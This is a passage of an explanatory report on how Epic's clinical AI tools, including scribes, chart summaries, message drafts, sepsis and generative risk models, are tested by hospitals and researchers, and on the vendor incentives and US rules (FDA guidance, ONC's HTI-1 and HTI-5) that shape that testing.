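The Veterans Health Administration, the US public health system for veterans, led a more direct test. Researchers recorded five simulated primary care visits and gave the recordings to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the largest gap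 was 23 points on a 50-point scale.

Some of the recordings were difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two had speakers with accents, one was noisy, and one had both people talking through masks. Real clinics have all of these, so it was fair to include them. But the human writers could concentrate on the recording, without a patient in front of them or another waiting. The test also scored the AI drafts before any clinician had corrected them. The results are therefore good evidence that clinicians need to check the drafts, but weaker evidence that the notes they finally sign are worse.

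The researchers did not disclose which vendors' products they tested, so a hospital choosing a scribe can't use the results to avoid the worst products.

Both randomized trials ended before Epic released AI Charting in February 2026. Their results may be a rough guide to how it performs, since all these tools do the same job, but the two UCLA estimates differ, which is a reason not to assume that one scribe performs like another.

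### Chart summaries: what gets left out

The UC San Diego study by Kahl and colleagues tested Epic's own summary tool. In August and September 2024, before the hospital put the tool into use, ten physicians tried it on recent patient records in a test environment. All nine authors worked at the university. Epic supplied the tool and required users to send the company structured feedback, but the researchers also asked the physicians for comments in their own words.

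The physicians rated 208 summaries and commented on 147 of them. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme, and one comment could fall under several:

| Theme | Times raised |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Limits on how much text the tool could read | 27 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Invented or wrong facts | 5 |
| Bias | 1 |

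One summary failed to mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had processed. Another got the severity of a patient's heart-valve disease wrong. The paper describes this error as a change from "severe" to "moderate" in one place and from "moderate" to "severe" in another. The first would be more dangerous because it could lead a doctor to delay treatment.

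Omissions came up about nine times as often as invented facts. The true ratio could be higher, because a doctor who reads a summary instead of the chart can question a false statement but may never learn what was left out. The study can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody systematically checked each summary against the notes, and ten physicians are too few to represent all users.

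The structured feedback that Epic required was more favourable than the free-text comments. Physicians marked 133 of the 208 summaries as positive, but made specific criticisms of some of these in the comments. A vendor that saw only the ratings would have missed these problems.

Researchers have also found errors in AI summaries from tools other than Epic's. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues compared GPT's summaries of emergency visits with the original notes. Reviewers found 11 cases of invented follow-up appointments and 15 cases where the model had filled in a passage that the researchers had blacked out. The second error is partly a product of the experiment, since real charts don't have blacked-out passages.

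Human summaries have faults too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, clinicians gave the AI's summary a higher average rating than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases. The AI's errors matter most when its summary replaces a careful reading of the chart. If a busy doctor would otherwise read only the latest note, even an incomplete summary could help.

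### Replies to patients

*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's draft replies to 51 messages from radiation oncology patients with drafts from two systems that the institution managed itself, one based on GPT-4.1 and the other on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six clinicians rated the drafts without knowing their source, and they preferred other drafts to Epic's.

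| | Epic | GPT-4.1 system | Gemini system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (out of 5) | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.39 |
| Expected editing effort (out of 4, lower is better) | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.41 |

The gap is large, but the researchers selected the messages and may have had a stake in the result if they helped build the local systems. A tool designed for one specialty should also beat a general one on that specialty's messages. Raters only estimated the editing effort, and nobody timed it.

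Hospitals have also tried AI-drafted replies to patient messages in daily use, mostly in Epic's inbox. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI replies, though most used simulated or de-identified messages. Raters often judged the AI's drafts as good as clinicians' replies, and sometimes more empathetic. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and when they did, they nearly always edited them first. Many felt the tool had lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

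British government departments found a similar gap with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that 20,000 civil servants had tried it in late 2024 and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own pilot, in which it also observed people working on tasks.

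Copilot users there made slides about seven minutes faster than colleagues without it, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, although users had reported saving time on this task. They did better at summarising reports. The department found no robust evidence that the reported time savings had raised productivity. A hospital that judges a drafting tool by a staff survey could also overestimate its benefits, because people notice how quickly a draft appears more easily than the time they spend fixing it.

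### Epic's models trained on pooled records

Epic's newest predictive models work more like an LLM than like its sepsis model. They treat a chart as a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, and learn to predict the next one. To estimate a patient's risk, the model continues the chart many times, producing a different possible future each time:

risk = futures in which the event occurs ÷ futures kept

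If 9 of 60 simulated futures include a heart attack within two years, the estimated risk is 15%. A single model can estimate the risk of many events this way, without separate training for each one. Since the result is a probability, evaluators can again use AUROC to test it.

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these models, Comet. Twelve of the 19 authors worked for Epic, five for Microsoft Research and two for Yale. They trained Comet on records from 118 million patients and tested it on 78 tasks. It generally matched or beat models built for a single task. However, it did worse than those models on every diagnosis the researchers tried to predict in patients treated for high cholesterol, and they could not explain why.

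In November 2026, *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) described a larger successor that also covers children and predicts deaths. Eleven of the paper's 17 authors work for Epic, and the rest are at universities and a children's hospital. The new model's AUROC for readmission within 30 days was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the previous model. Outside tests of Epic's older readmission model average 0.70, but the 0.80 comes from the developers' own test on different patients, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much better the new model is.

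Its results for predicting death also depend on which patients are included. The AUROC was 0.92 for death within a year of an outpatient visit, but that group included people who had come for immunizations and routine prenatal checks, whom any model can easily rank below the seriously ill. Among hospice patients, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.85. Some of the recorded outcomes may be wrong, since Cosmos can miss deaths at home.

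How the researchers handled unfinished simulations could affect the estimated risks. Each simulated future has a length limit. If one reaches that limit before the period ends and the event hasn't occurred, the model tries again a few times, and the researchers discard the simulation if it still doesn't finish. Suppose 6 of 60 futures include a death, 40 reach the end of the year without one, and 14 never finish. The estimated risk is 6 ÷ 46, or 13%, but it would have been 10% if the patient had survived in all 14. The researchers acknowledge that discarding these simulations particularly affects patients with many events in their charts.

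No independent test of either model seems to have appeared yet. The developers tested Curiosity on patients they held back from training, but those patients came from the same pool of hospitals, so by the usual standard this was internal validation, regardless of how many patients were included.

External validation may be hard to arrange, because Epic offers Cosmos data and the tools built on it only to health systems that contribute their records. Most hospitals able to test Curiosity will therefore have contributed records to its training data. They can still run a useful test on patients treated after April 16, 2025, when those data end. Researchers at participating organizations have had access to the first Curiosity models since February 2026. Nagarathnam and colleagues write that "several gaps remain before routine clinical use is feasible" and call for prospective and local testing.

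### Why text is harder to test than a fixed score

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model had fixed weights, so hospitals were still running the same formula a year after it was tested, but a generative tool can change suddenly. The Wisconsin researchers warned that hospitals had "no control or notice of sudden tool updates or bug fixes", and that nothing guaranteed a scribe would work the same way in week 15 as in week 2. Every two weeks, they checked usage and documentation figures for sudden shifts. A hospital could also ask for a contract that requires notice of changes to the tool.

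Companies update these tools faster than journals publish studies of them. The UC San Diego team tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could process 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) at a time, including its own answer. By the time the study came out in January 2026, newer models could process about 50 times as much. The 27 complaints about text limits may no longer apply to Epic's current tool. The omissions may have persisted, since some involved facts in notes that the model had processed, but only a new test could show whether they have.

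Because there is no single right answer, every score also depends on the judge. The two experts who sorted the San Diego comments into themes agreed only partly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect). Human grading is also slow, so some researchers use an LLM instead. The Wisconsin team apparently did this for 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. The Wisconsin and Veterans studies used different notes, scales and judges, so their results can't be compared directly, though Wisconsin's looks much better. An LLM judge may also miss the same kinds of error that an LLM writer makes, so researchers need to check a sample of its grades against clinicians' grades.

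Clinicians' edits to the drafts make it harder to tell what a test has measured. Harvey and colleagues found that clinicians reported changing less than a quarter of the text in 84% of notes. The drafts may have been good, or the clinicians may have read them too quickly. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many the clinicians catch.

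An error in a note can have several causes. The microphone may have missed a word, the speech recognition may have misheard it, the LLM may have invented something, or the screen may have made the mistake hard to spot. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) recommends examining these causes separately. Two of the five authors work for Suki, which sells an AI scribe, so they have an interest in how hospitals assign blame. The paper points out that record vendors such as Epic restrict what an outside company's tool can display and how clinicians interact with it. If Epic's scribe beats a partner's inside Epic's software, evaluators would have to establish whether it writes better notes or just has better access to the screen.

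## How do these tools reach patients without an independent test?

Epic builds an AI feature and sends it to customers in a software update. At the hospital, a committee approves the feature, the IT department switches it on, and a score or a draft appears on a clinician's screen. An independent evaluator could test the feature before its release, before the hospital signs a contract, in a silent trial, or in the first months of use, but it can also pass through all of these stages untested.

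Federal rules seldom require an independent test, and in October 2026 the government repealed a rule requiring record vendors to tell users how they had validated a predictive tool (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Epic considers testing to be its customers' job, and told Tech Brew (2021) that organizations need to do "validation, analysis, and tuning" before deployment.

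### A tool nobody has to buy

A hospital that wants a risk score from an outside company has to agree on a price, check the company's security and connect the product to its records. At each stage, someone can ask whether the product works. Epic's first sepsis model was already built into the record system, and Epic doesn't charge for it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The Michigan researchers blamed its spread to hundreds of hospitals on "ease of integration within the EHR and loose federal regulations", Healthcare Innovation reports.

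Epic charges for many of its newer tools, either by use or through a bundle called the AI suite, according to *Epic’s AI shift* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Health systems begin activating Epic’s new features*, also in Becker's, reports that Penn State Health, a six-hospital system in Pennsylvania, signed up for the full suite while it was still deciding which tools to turn on first. A hospital that has paid for the bundle still chooses which tools its clinicians see, but turning one down may not save it any money. In that case, the price no longer gives anyone a reason to ask for evidence.

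When a hospital is charged by use, it still has a reason to ask what an AI tool is worth, although a cost review doesn't test the tool's accuracy. UVA Health in Virginia expects its projections of AI costs to shape which Epic tools it adopts next, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘blistering’ pace* (2026), a collection of hospital technology chiefs' reactions to Epic's August 2026 customer meeting.

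Features that Epic has only announced can also affect what hospitals buy. MedStar Health in Maryland has been signing shorter contracts with other vendors while it waits to see how quickly Epic's tools mature. A vendor with good evidence for its product could therefore lose a customer to an Epic tool that no one outside Epic has tested.

### New features every three months

Epic now produces more features for each quarterly update than it used to in 18 months, according to Cherodeep Goswami, the chief information officer of Providence. Eric Neil, who has the same job at UW Medicine in Seattle, told Becker's Hospital Review that "we just don't have the resources and time and capacity to go pilot everything".

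In March 2025 Epic said it had 125 generative AI features in development. Suppose a hospital can run three silent trials at a time and each takes four months. It could test nine features a year, and would need almost 14 years to test all 125. Many features don't need a full trial, since a poor draft of a billing letter does little harm, but someone still has to decide which features need one.

UW Health in Wisconsin now reserves its most thorough reviews for new kinds of features and fast-tracks those that resemble ones it has already approved. This is a sensible way to ration staff time, but a feature's similarity to an approved one is weak evidence that it is accurate. Epic's deterioration and end-of-life models are both risk scores, yet only the deterioration model matched Epic's figures in outside tests.

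Test results also go out of date faster than they used to. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham said that a hospital could once set a disappointing feature aside for a year or more, but that now it might be much better after three months. Such rapid changes can also make a good result obsolete.

Epic has a programme, Launchpad, to speed up adoption further. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic introduces Launchpad to fuel faster generative AI adoption among providers* describes how Epic staff help customers set up generative tools, starting with ten that Sean McGunigal, Epic's director of AI, said every organization "really should turn on basically immediately". Epic promised results "in a matter of days". At the time, 377 of Epic's customers, more than half, were using at least one of its generative features.

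McGunigal said Epic had chosen the ten because they had the greatest impact. As an example of the benefits customers reported, Epic's executives said pilots at the Mayo Clinic had saved nurses about 30 seconds per patient message. Measured time savings were inconsistent in published pilots of such tools.

Through Launchpad, Epic also helps hospitals update their process for reviewing AI tools. McGunigal explained that this is because hospital committees were used to statistical models with measured performance and couldn't get the same information about generative tools. Epic has a point, since text needs different measures from a risk score. But a committee that takes advice on its procedures from the vendor may not learn to ask for counts of omissions and invented facts.

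### Grants for adopting new features

In July 2021 the health news outlet STAT News reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. The money came through the Honor Roll, a programme Epic launched in 2017. According to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the investigation, hospitals could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if they started using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades. In a passage quoted by the AI Incident Database, STAT's reporters described Epic's business goals as clashing with the need for "careful, independent review of algorithms".

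Glenn Cohen, a health law specialist at Harvard, objected that Epic was also citing its adoption rates as a sign of success. If hospitals adopt a model partly because the vendor pays them, the number of users is weaker evidence that the model is good. Cohen added that Epic had not published the exact criteria or how it calculated the payments.

Epic answered that the programme was voluntary and rewarded features that save lives, exchange data and improve satisfaction. It required members to have a model for the early prediction of sepsis, because sepsis is the leading cause of death in hospitals, but they could use another vendor's model or build their own. This fairly answers the charge that Epic was paying hospitals to use its own sepsis model, but hospitals could meet the requirement with Epic's model free of charge, while any other would take money or work.

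The programme is still running. Its 2025 grants included $748,000 for New York City's public hospitals and $261,000 for TidalHealth in Maryland, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *64 health systems make Epic’s 2025 Honor Roll* (2025). In 2026, FMOL Health in Louisiana received $755,000 and Temple Health in Philadelphia received $418,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026).

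That article lists eight areas in which Epic judges hospitals, including population health, patient experience and "staying current". Testing is not one of them, although it may appear in the detailed rules. A second programme, Gold Stars, offers no money but scores each health system on how many Epic features it has set up and how thoroughly staff use them. Judy Faulkner, Epic's founder, told customers that health systems with more stars do better financially, but cautioned that the company couldn't say the stars were the cause.

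These sums are small for a large health system. Northwell's $1.2 billion Epic project costs about 1,600 times as much as FMOL's grant. The money probably doesn't determine whether a hospital adopts a model, but it does reward adoption, and no comparable reward for testing is known.

Honor Roll grants also make it harder to treat hospitals' own tests as independent. MetroHealth, whose randomized study is the best evidence in favour of the first sepsis model, reached the top tier of the Honor Roll in 2026. That was four years after it published the study, and the grants go to institutions rather than researchers. Still, to know whether the vendor pays the testers, a reader also needs to know about grants to their employer.

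### How many hospitals say they test

The best national evidence comes from a yearly American Hospital Association survey, which usually goes to a hospital's chief information officer. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analyzed the answers of 2,425 hospitals for 2023. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, that is, for whether they work equally well for different groups of patients.

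The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that oversees certification of record systems, helps pay for the survey. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) adds the survey's 2024 answers. The percentages are shares of the hospitals that used predictive AI, except in the first row.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
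|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI in their record system | 66% | 71% |
| Had models from their record vendor | 79% | 80% |
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

ONC's headline figure for 2024 is that 82% of hospitals tested for accuracy, but this includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The 61% from Nong's team is close to ONC's 2023 figure for hospitals that tested all or most of their models. On that stricter measure, testing has clearly increased, though about one in five American hospitals still used predictive AI in 2024 without reporting that they had tested most of it for accuracy. Monitoring after a model goes live was less common, with 58% of hospitals using predictive AI reporting it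 for all or most of their models.

Testing also varies widely among hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports that Nong's team found more testing in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. ONC's figures for 2024 show similar differences. The last two columns give the share of users that tested all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Models from record vendor | Built own models | Tested accuracy | Tested bias |
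|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 23% | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a system | 79% | 55% | 76% | 62% |
| Critical access | 90% | 44% | 59% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 77% | 52% | 74% | 60% |
| Market-leading record vendor | 90% | 56% | 80% | 64% |
| Any other record vendor | 59% | 38% | 52% | 45% |

Critical access hospitals are small, remote hospitals with at most about 25 beds. Nine in ten of those with predictive AI got models from their record vendor, and they tested less than other hospitals. Nong told McDill that such hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may suit a very different group of patients. The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and those in larger systems grew from 2023 to 2024, as the rate rose from 66% to 76% in system hospitals and fell from 44% to 41% in independent ones.

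The two rows on record vendors don't consistently show that dependence on a platform leads to less testing. ONC found that customers of the market leader, which it doesn't name but which can only be Epic, reported far more testing than other vendors' customers. But according to ACDIS's *61% of hospitals using AI-systems do not evaluate models for bias*, Nong's team concluded that hospitals relying on their record vendor's models were less likely to test locally. The ACDIS headline is wrong, because 61% is the share of hospitals that tested for accuracy.

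Both findings can be true. Epic's customers include many large systems with data scientists, who can build models and test the ones they are given. ONC didn't adjust for hospital size or wealth, so the difference may have little to do with Epic. The survey also asked about all of a hospital's models together, so a hospital that had tested its own ten models and none of Epic's three could truthfully answer "most".

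Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were also more likely to test them than hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The researchers suspected "a misperception that administrative applications of AI are lower risk than clinical tools". Yet ONC found that administrative uses were growing fastest. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of users applying predictive AI to billing rose from 36% to 61%, and the share applying it to scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. Scheduling includes predicting missed appointments, and Epic's model for this was one of its weakest in outside tests.

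### What the survey answers are worth

All these figures are self-reported, and a hospital could count a model as evaluated after very little testing. The survey asked what share of a hospital's models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". Both a chart review by independent statisticians and a quick report generated by the vendor's software would count. The questions on testing did not cover how many patients were included, how the outcome was defined, whether the test came before or after the model went live, or what the results were.

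The words "or health system" also matter. If one hospital in a network of nine tests a model and gets a good result, all nine could report a local evaluation. In the network that Lyons and colleagues studied, the first sepsis model's performance varied so much between hospitals that a test at one could have been badly misleading for another.

Some of the answers seem to come from head offices. In 2023, 85% of for-profit hospitals tested for accuracy and the same share tested for bias. In 2024, both shares were 83%. The share that said they built their own models fell from 83% to 43% in a single year. Hundreds of hospitals are unlikely to have made the same change independently, so a few big chains probably answered for all their sites and then changed their answers. ONC says that decisions made by whole systems explain part of the shift in where models come from.

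In 2024, 82% of hospitals said they had tested at least a few models for accuracy and 15% said they didn't know, which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, but even that person may not know whether anyone has run a test when several groups share responsibility. Three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four.

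Only about half of hospitals responded to the survey in 2024. ONC adjusted for size, ownership and several other traits, but hospitals that are proud of their testing may still have been more willing to answer, in which case the true rates of testing are lower.

Less is known about the testing of generative tools. Everson and colleagues found that almost a third of hospitals had one in their record system in 2024, and another quarter planned to add one within a year. By the 2025 survey, generative AI had overtaken predictive AI, according to Richwine and colleagues. Everson's team reported that hospitals planning to adopt within a year had more evaluation practices in place than those already using the tools, so the first adopters were not the most careful. But the survey's 2024 question about testing covered only predictive models, so the answers show how hospitals evaluated their risk scores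 but not whether anyone checked the drafts that generative tools wrote.

The American Hospital Association (2026) survey form asks about the two kinds of tool separately. It also asks hospitals what share of their AI tools they have development and testing information for, such as training data and test results. The answers should show how many hospitals use tools whose test results they have never had.

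### Why so few results become public

By ONC's figures, roughly 860 of the responding hospitals that used the market-leading record system had tested all or most of their predictive models for accuracy. That count is an estimate because ONC weighted its percentages, and there may have been fewer separate tests because hospitals in one health system may share them. But Patel and colleagues found only 22 studies of Epic's models, published over more than seven years, that met their criteria. If even a small share of the hospitals' survey answers are accurate, most of the test results have not been published.

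Contracts could be one reason these tools reach patients without an independent test. Record vendors have used "gag clauses", which restrict what customers may say about the software. Congress acted against these clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022), a plain-language guide to the rule, says vendors of certified record systems may not put such clauses in any contract signed since June 30, 2020. They must remove older clauses when they next change or renew the contract, and until then must tell customers every year that they won't enforce them. ModMed, a record vendor, makes this promise in its *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*.

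The ban covers six subjects, listed in *§ 170.403 Communications* on eCFR, the government's online text of the rule. They are usability, exchange of data with other systems, security, users' experiences, the vendor's business practices in exchanging data, and how a customer has used the software. Accuracy isn't one of them, but a study of how often a hospital's alerts were right would seem to count as users' experience or the hospital's use of the software. ONC's guide confirms that the protection extends to researchers.

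On a plain reading of the text, the vendor's power depends on what a hospital wants to disclose:

| What the hospital discloses | Can the vendor forbid it? |
|---|---|
| How accurate the alerts were for its own patients | Probably not |
| A screenshot of an alert | No, but the vendor can limit the number and ban alterations |
| The model's formula and weights | Probably, since users don't see them on screen |
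| The whole model brief | Probably, to protect intellectual property, though short quotations can be "fair use" |
| What it learned only by helping to test an unreleased product | Yes, until the release |
| A safety hazard, reported to a government agency | No, even if the report includes confidential information |

Another limit is that the rule applies only to certified software. It is not obvious whether an AI feature that a hospital licenses separately counts as part of the certified record system. The October 2026 deregulation seems to have left the ban itself unchanged, since communications are not among the vendor conditions listed in the contents of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

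A hospital can publish how well a model worked but may not be free to publish the Epic model brief it compared the results with. Only customers can see these briefs, so a hospital that is still choosing between Epic and a competitor can't make that comparison itself.

### Law, capacity or incentive?

The law is probably the smallest of the barriers to testing. The same contract rules protect rural and university hospitals, but the two groups report very different amounts of testing. Michigan's researchers published damaging results about the first sepsis model in 2021 and again in 2024. A hospital also doesn't need Epic's permission to compare the scores stored in its own database with what happened to the patients. Secrecy about formulas and model briefs makes a poor result harder to explain, but it doesn't make the result harder to discover.

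For small hospitals, the main barrier is practical. Epic offers software for validating models and lets hospitals localize some of them, but hospitals need people to do the work. A remote hospital with 5,000 hospital or emergency visits a year would need seven years of records to reach the number Epic recommends for localizing the second sepsis model, and the oldest records would be badly out of date. The work can be slow even for large systems. Some hospitals told STAT that refining the first sepsis model had benefited patients, but only after at least a year.

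Large hospitals have the staff to test these tools, and most say they do, so incentives matter more for them than staffing. Writing up an internal check as a paper takes months and mainly benefits other hospitals. The hospital's own staff learn nothing new from a favourable paper, and an unfavourable one may strain relations with a vendor the hospital can't easily leave. Adopting a tool has more immediate rewards, including Epic's grants and the time clinicians hope to save.

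Waiting for an independent test can also delay improvements. If outsiders had had to test each new version before anyone could switch it on, more patients would have stayed on the first sepsis model, which was weaker than its replacement. Building a tool into the record system can also help patients. MetroHealth's alert led to earlier antibiotics because the score could go straight from the record to a pharmacist, which is harder to arrange with a separate product.

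A hospital may also reasonably ask only whether a new tool is better than what it has. In 2021 Epic pointed to a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system in which the first sepsis model was more accurate than the warning score in use there. Beating the existing score is a lower standard than matching the vendor's figures, but it is the comparison that matters to that hospital's patients, and it still required a test.

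Hospitals that use the same model now either repeat much of the same evaluation work or skip it. Neil, the technology chief at UW Medicine, would like them to find ways to evaluate new tools together.

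## What must vendors prove or disclose by law?

American law doesn't require a record vendor to let outsiders test a predictive model before hospitals use it. Two federal agencies provide limited oversight. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, which can include software, and ONC sets the requirements for federal certification of record systems. In 2026 the FDA loosened its policy on decision-support software. ONC repealed its disclosure rule for predictive tools, partly on the ground that the FDA was responsible for the safety of algorithms.

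### When decision-support software is a medical device

A company that wants to sell a new kind of medical device normally has to give the FDA evidence that the device is safe and works, unless it poses little risk. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Software has to meet all four conditions in the table to be excluded. The second column gives the FDA's interpretation from its September 2022 guidance.

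| Condition in the Act | The FDA's reading in 2022 |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or monitors | A series of repeated measurements can count as a signal pattern |
| It works with medical information, about the patient or in general | This means information that clinicians would normally discuss with each other or with a patient |
| It supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | A risk score for a specific disease doesn't qualify, nor does an alarm that calls for an urgent decision |
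| It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so as not to rely mainly on the software | The vendor should explain the logic, the data and the validation results in plain language |

The Act mentions neither risk scores nor urgency. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw the guidance, arguing that the agency had gone beyond what Congress wrote.

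The FDA's examples of devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model fits that description closely. It would probably have failed the third condition both because it scored the risk of one disease and because its purpose was to raise an alarm. Whether it met the fourth was more arguable, since hospital administrators could look up the formula, but a nurse who saw a score of 7 could hardly work through it at the bedside.

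However, FDA guidance isn't legally binding, and the agency is not known to have acted against Epic over the model. Epic released version 2 about two months after the guidance came out, again without FDA authorization.

The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. It now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also eased its position on some risk scores. Urgency still counts against an exemption, since a doctor responding to an alarm has little time to check the reasoning behind it. The FDA therefore probably still considers a sepsis alert a device.

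Epic's other models have a better claim to be exempt from FDA review. Nobody has to act within minutes on a readmission score or an estimate of the risk of dying within a year. The Act separately exempts administrative software, which includes software that only predicts missed appointments. The legal test depends on a tool's purpose and how well a clinician can check it, not on its accuracy. The models for end-of-life risk and missed appointments had two of the largest shortfalls in outside tests, yet they are among the least likely to need FDA review.

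### What an authorized sepsis tool had to show

In April 2024 the FDA authorized the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, through its De Novo route. This route is for devices that pose low to moderate risk and have no equivalent already on the market.

The ImmunoScore has a narrower use than Epic's model, which scores patients whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The ImmunoScore runs when a doctor suspects an infection and has ordered a blood culture, and it estimates the risk of sepsis within 24 hours. It uses up to 22 measurements, including procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, which are blood markers of inflammation.

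Prenosis published its validation study in *NEJM AI* in 2024. The study covered 3,457 patients, and the company measured performance in three separate groups:

| Group | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the model | 2,366 | 0.85 |
| Internal validation | 393 | 0.80 |
| External validation | 698 | 0.81 |

Version 2 of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 in the four-system test, which covered more than 300 times as many encounters as the ImmunoScore's external validation. An FDA-authorized model can therefore have less published outside evidence than one the FDA never reviewed. The results don't show that Epic's model is better, because every ImmunoScore patient was already a suspected case, which makes it harder to rank patients by risk.

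FDA authorization also isn't an independent evaluation. Prenosis ran the study, and its employees were among the authors. But FDA reviewers could question the definition of sepsis and the choice of patients, and they could refuse to authorize the product. The agency publishes a summary of the evidence behind each De Novo decision. The FDA didn't require proof that patients fared better when doctors used the score.

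Epic's second version would fit this regulatory system awkwardly, because hospitals retrain it on their own patients, so each hospital has a slightly different model. The FDA can approve a plan for later changes in advance. In such a plan, Epic would have to specify how each hospital retrains the model and what result would make the retrained copy unacceptable. That would be useful in itself, since the four hospital systems needed such different alert thresholds.

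### The 31 facts vendors had to supply

ONC's certification programme is formally voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so a major record vendor can't easily ignore it. In its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) used certification to make vendors describe their predictive tools.

Before HTI-1, vendors had to disclose some facts about simpler decision support, such as who developed it, who funded it and when it was last revised, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). HTI-1 extended this to 31 "source attributes" for tools that learn from data. Vendors had to have these attributes ready by the end of 2024.

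| Subject | Attributes | What the vendor had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | Who built and funded the tool, and what it produces |
| Purpose | 4 | The intended patients, users and role in decisions |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits |
| Development data | 4 | Whom the data included, and whether inputs such as race or age were used |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps taken to reduce bias |
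| External validation | 4 | Where it took place, on whom, how, and who did it |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness in internal and external tests, and any studies of outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How anyone would check accuracy and fairness over time |
| Updates | 2 | How often the model changes, and how faults get corrected |

Vendors had to describe any external validation of a model, but they didn't have to carry it out. If nobody had tested the model on patients from elsewhere, the vendor could mark that information as unavailable. The vendor had to name whoever ran the validation, but it didn't have to be independent, so the vendor could run it itself. ONC also set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could disclose an AUROC of 0.55 and still supply the model.

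Vendors also did not have to make the attributes public. They had to give users a plain-language description "via direct display, drill down, or link out", in HIMSS's wording, but a patient, or a researcher whose hospital used another record system, had no right to see it. According to a law firm's note on LexBlog, the duty covered only predictive tools supplied as part of certified software. A hospital that bought a risk score separately from an outside company had to ask for the same facts itself.

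HTI-1 also required vendors to analyze and reduce the risks of their predictive tools, and to publish a summary of how they did so. Epic's summary, *Predictive DSI* (2025), covers eight characteristics, including validity, fairness and safety. Epic writes that, for its riskier models, it "may use" processes such as validation by clinical experts among its own employees and customers. Epic reviews its models quarterly or twice a year to decide which to improve or retire. It investigates reported risks and sends significant findings to the organizations that use the model.

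The document contains no performance figures for any model. It discloses that Epic has a process for finding faults, but not which faults Epic has found or whether the sepsis model works.

### What the October 2026 rule removes

ONC released the final version of its deregulatory rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. ONC says in the rule's opening that it is removing "burdensome and unnecessary requirements" so that developers have more time for what health providers need. It also expects lower barriers to entry to increase competition among record vendors and give hospitals more choice.

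Most of HTI-5 takes effect on December 28, 2026, and a few amendments follow on January 1, 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic reports that the change to predictive tools takes effect on the December date. The 31 attributes will have been compulsory for just under two years by then.

Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, goes through the affected paragraphs of the certification rules:

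| Requirement | Under HTI-5 |
|---|---|
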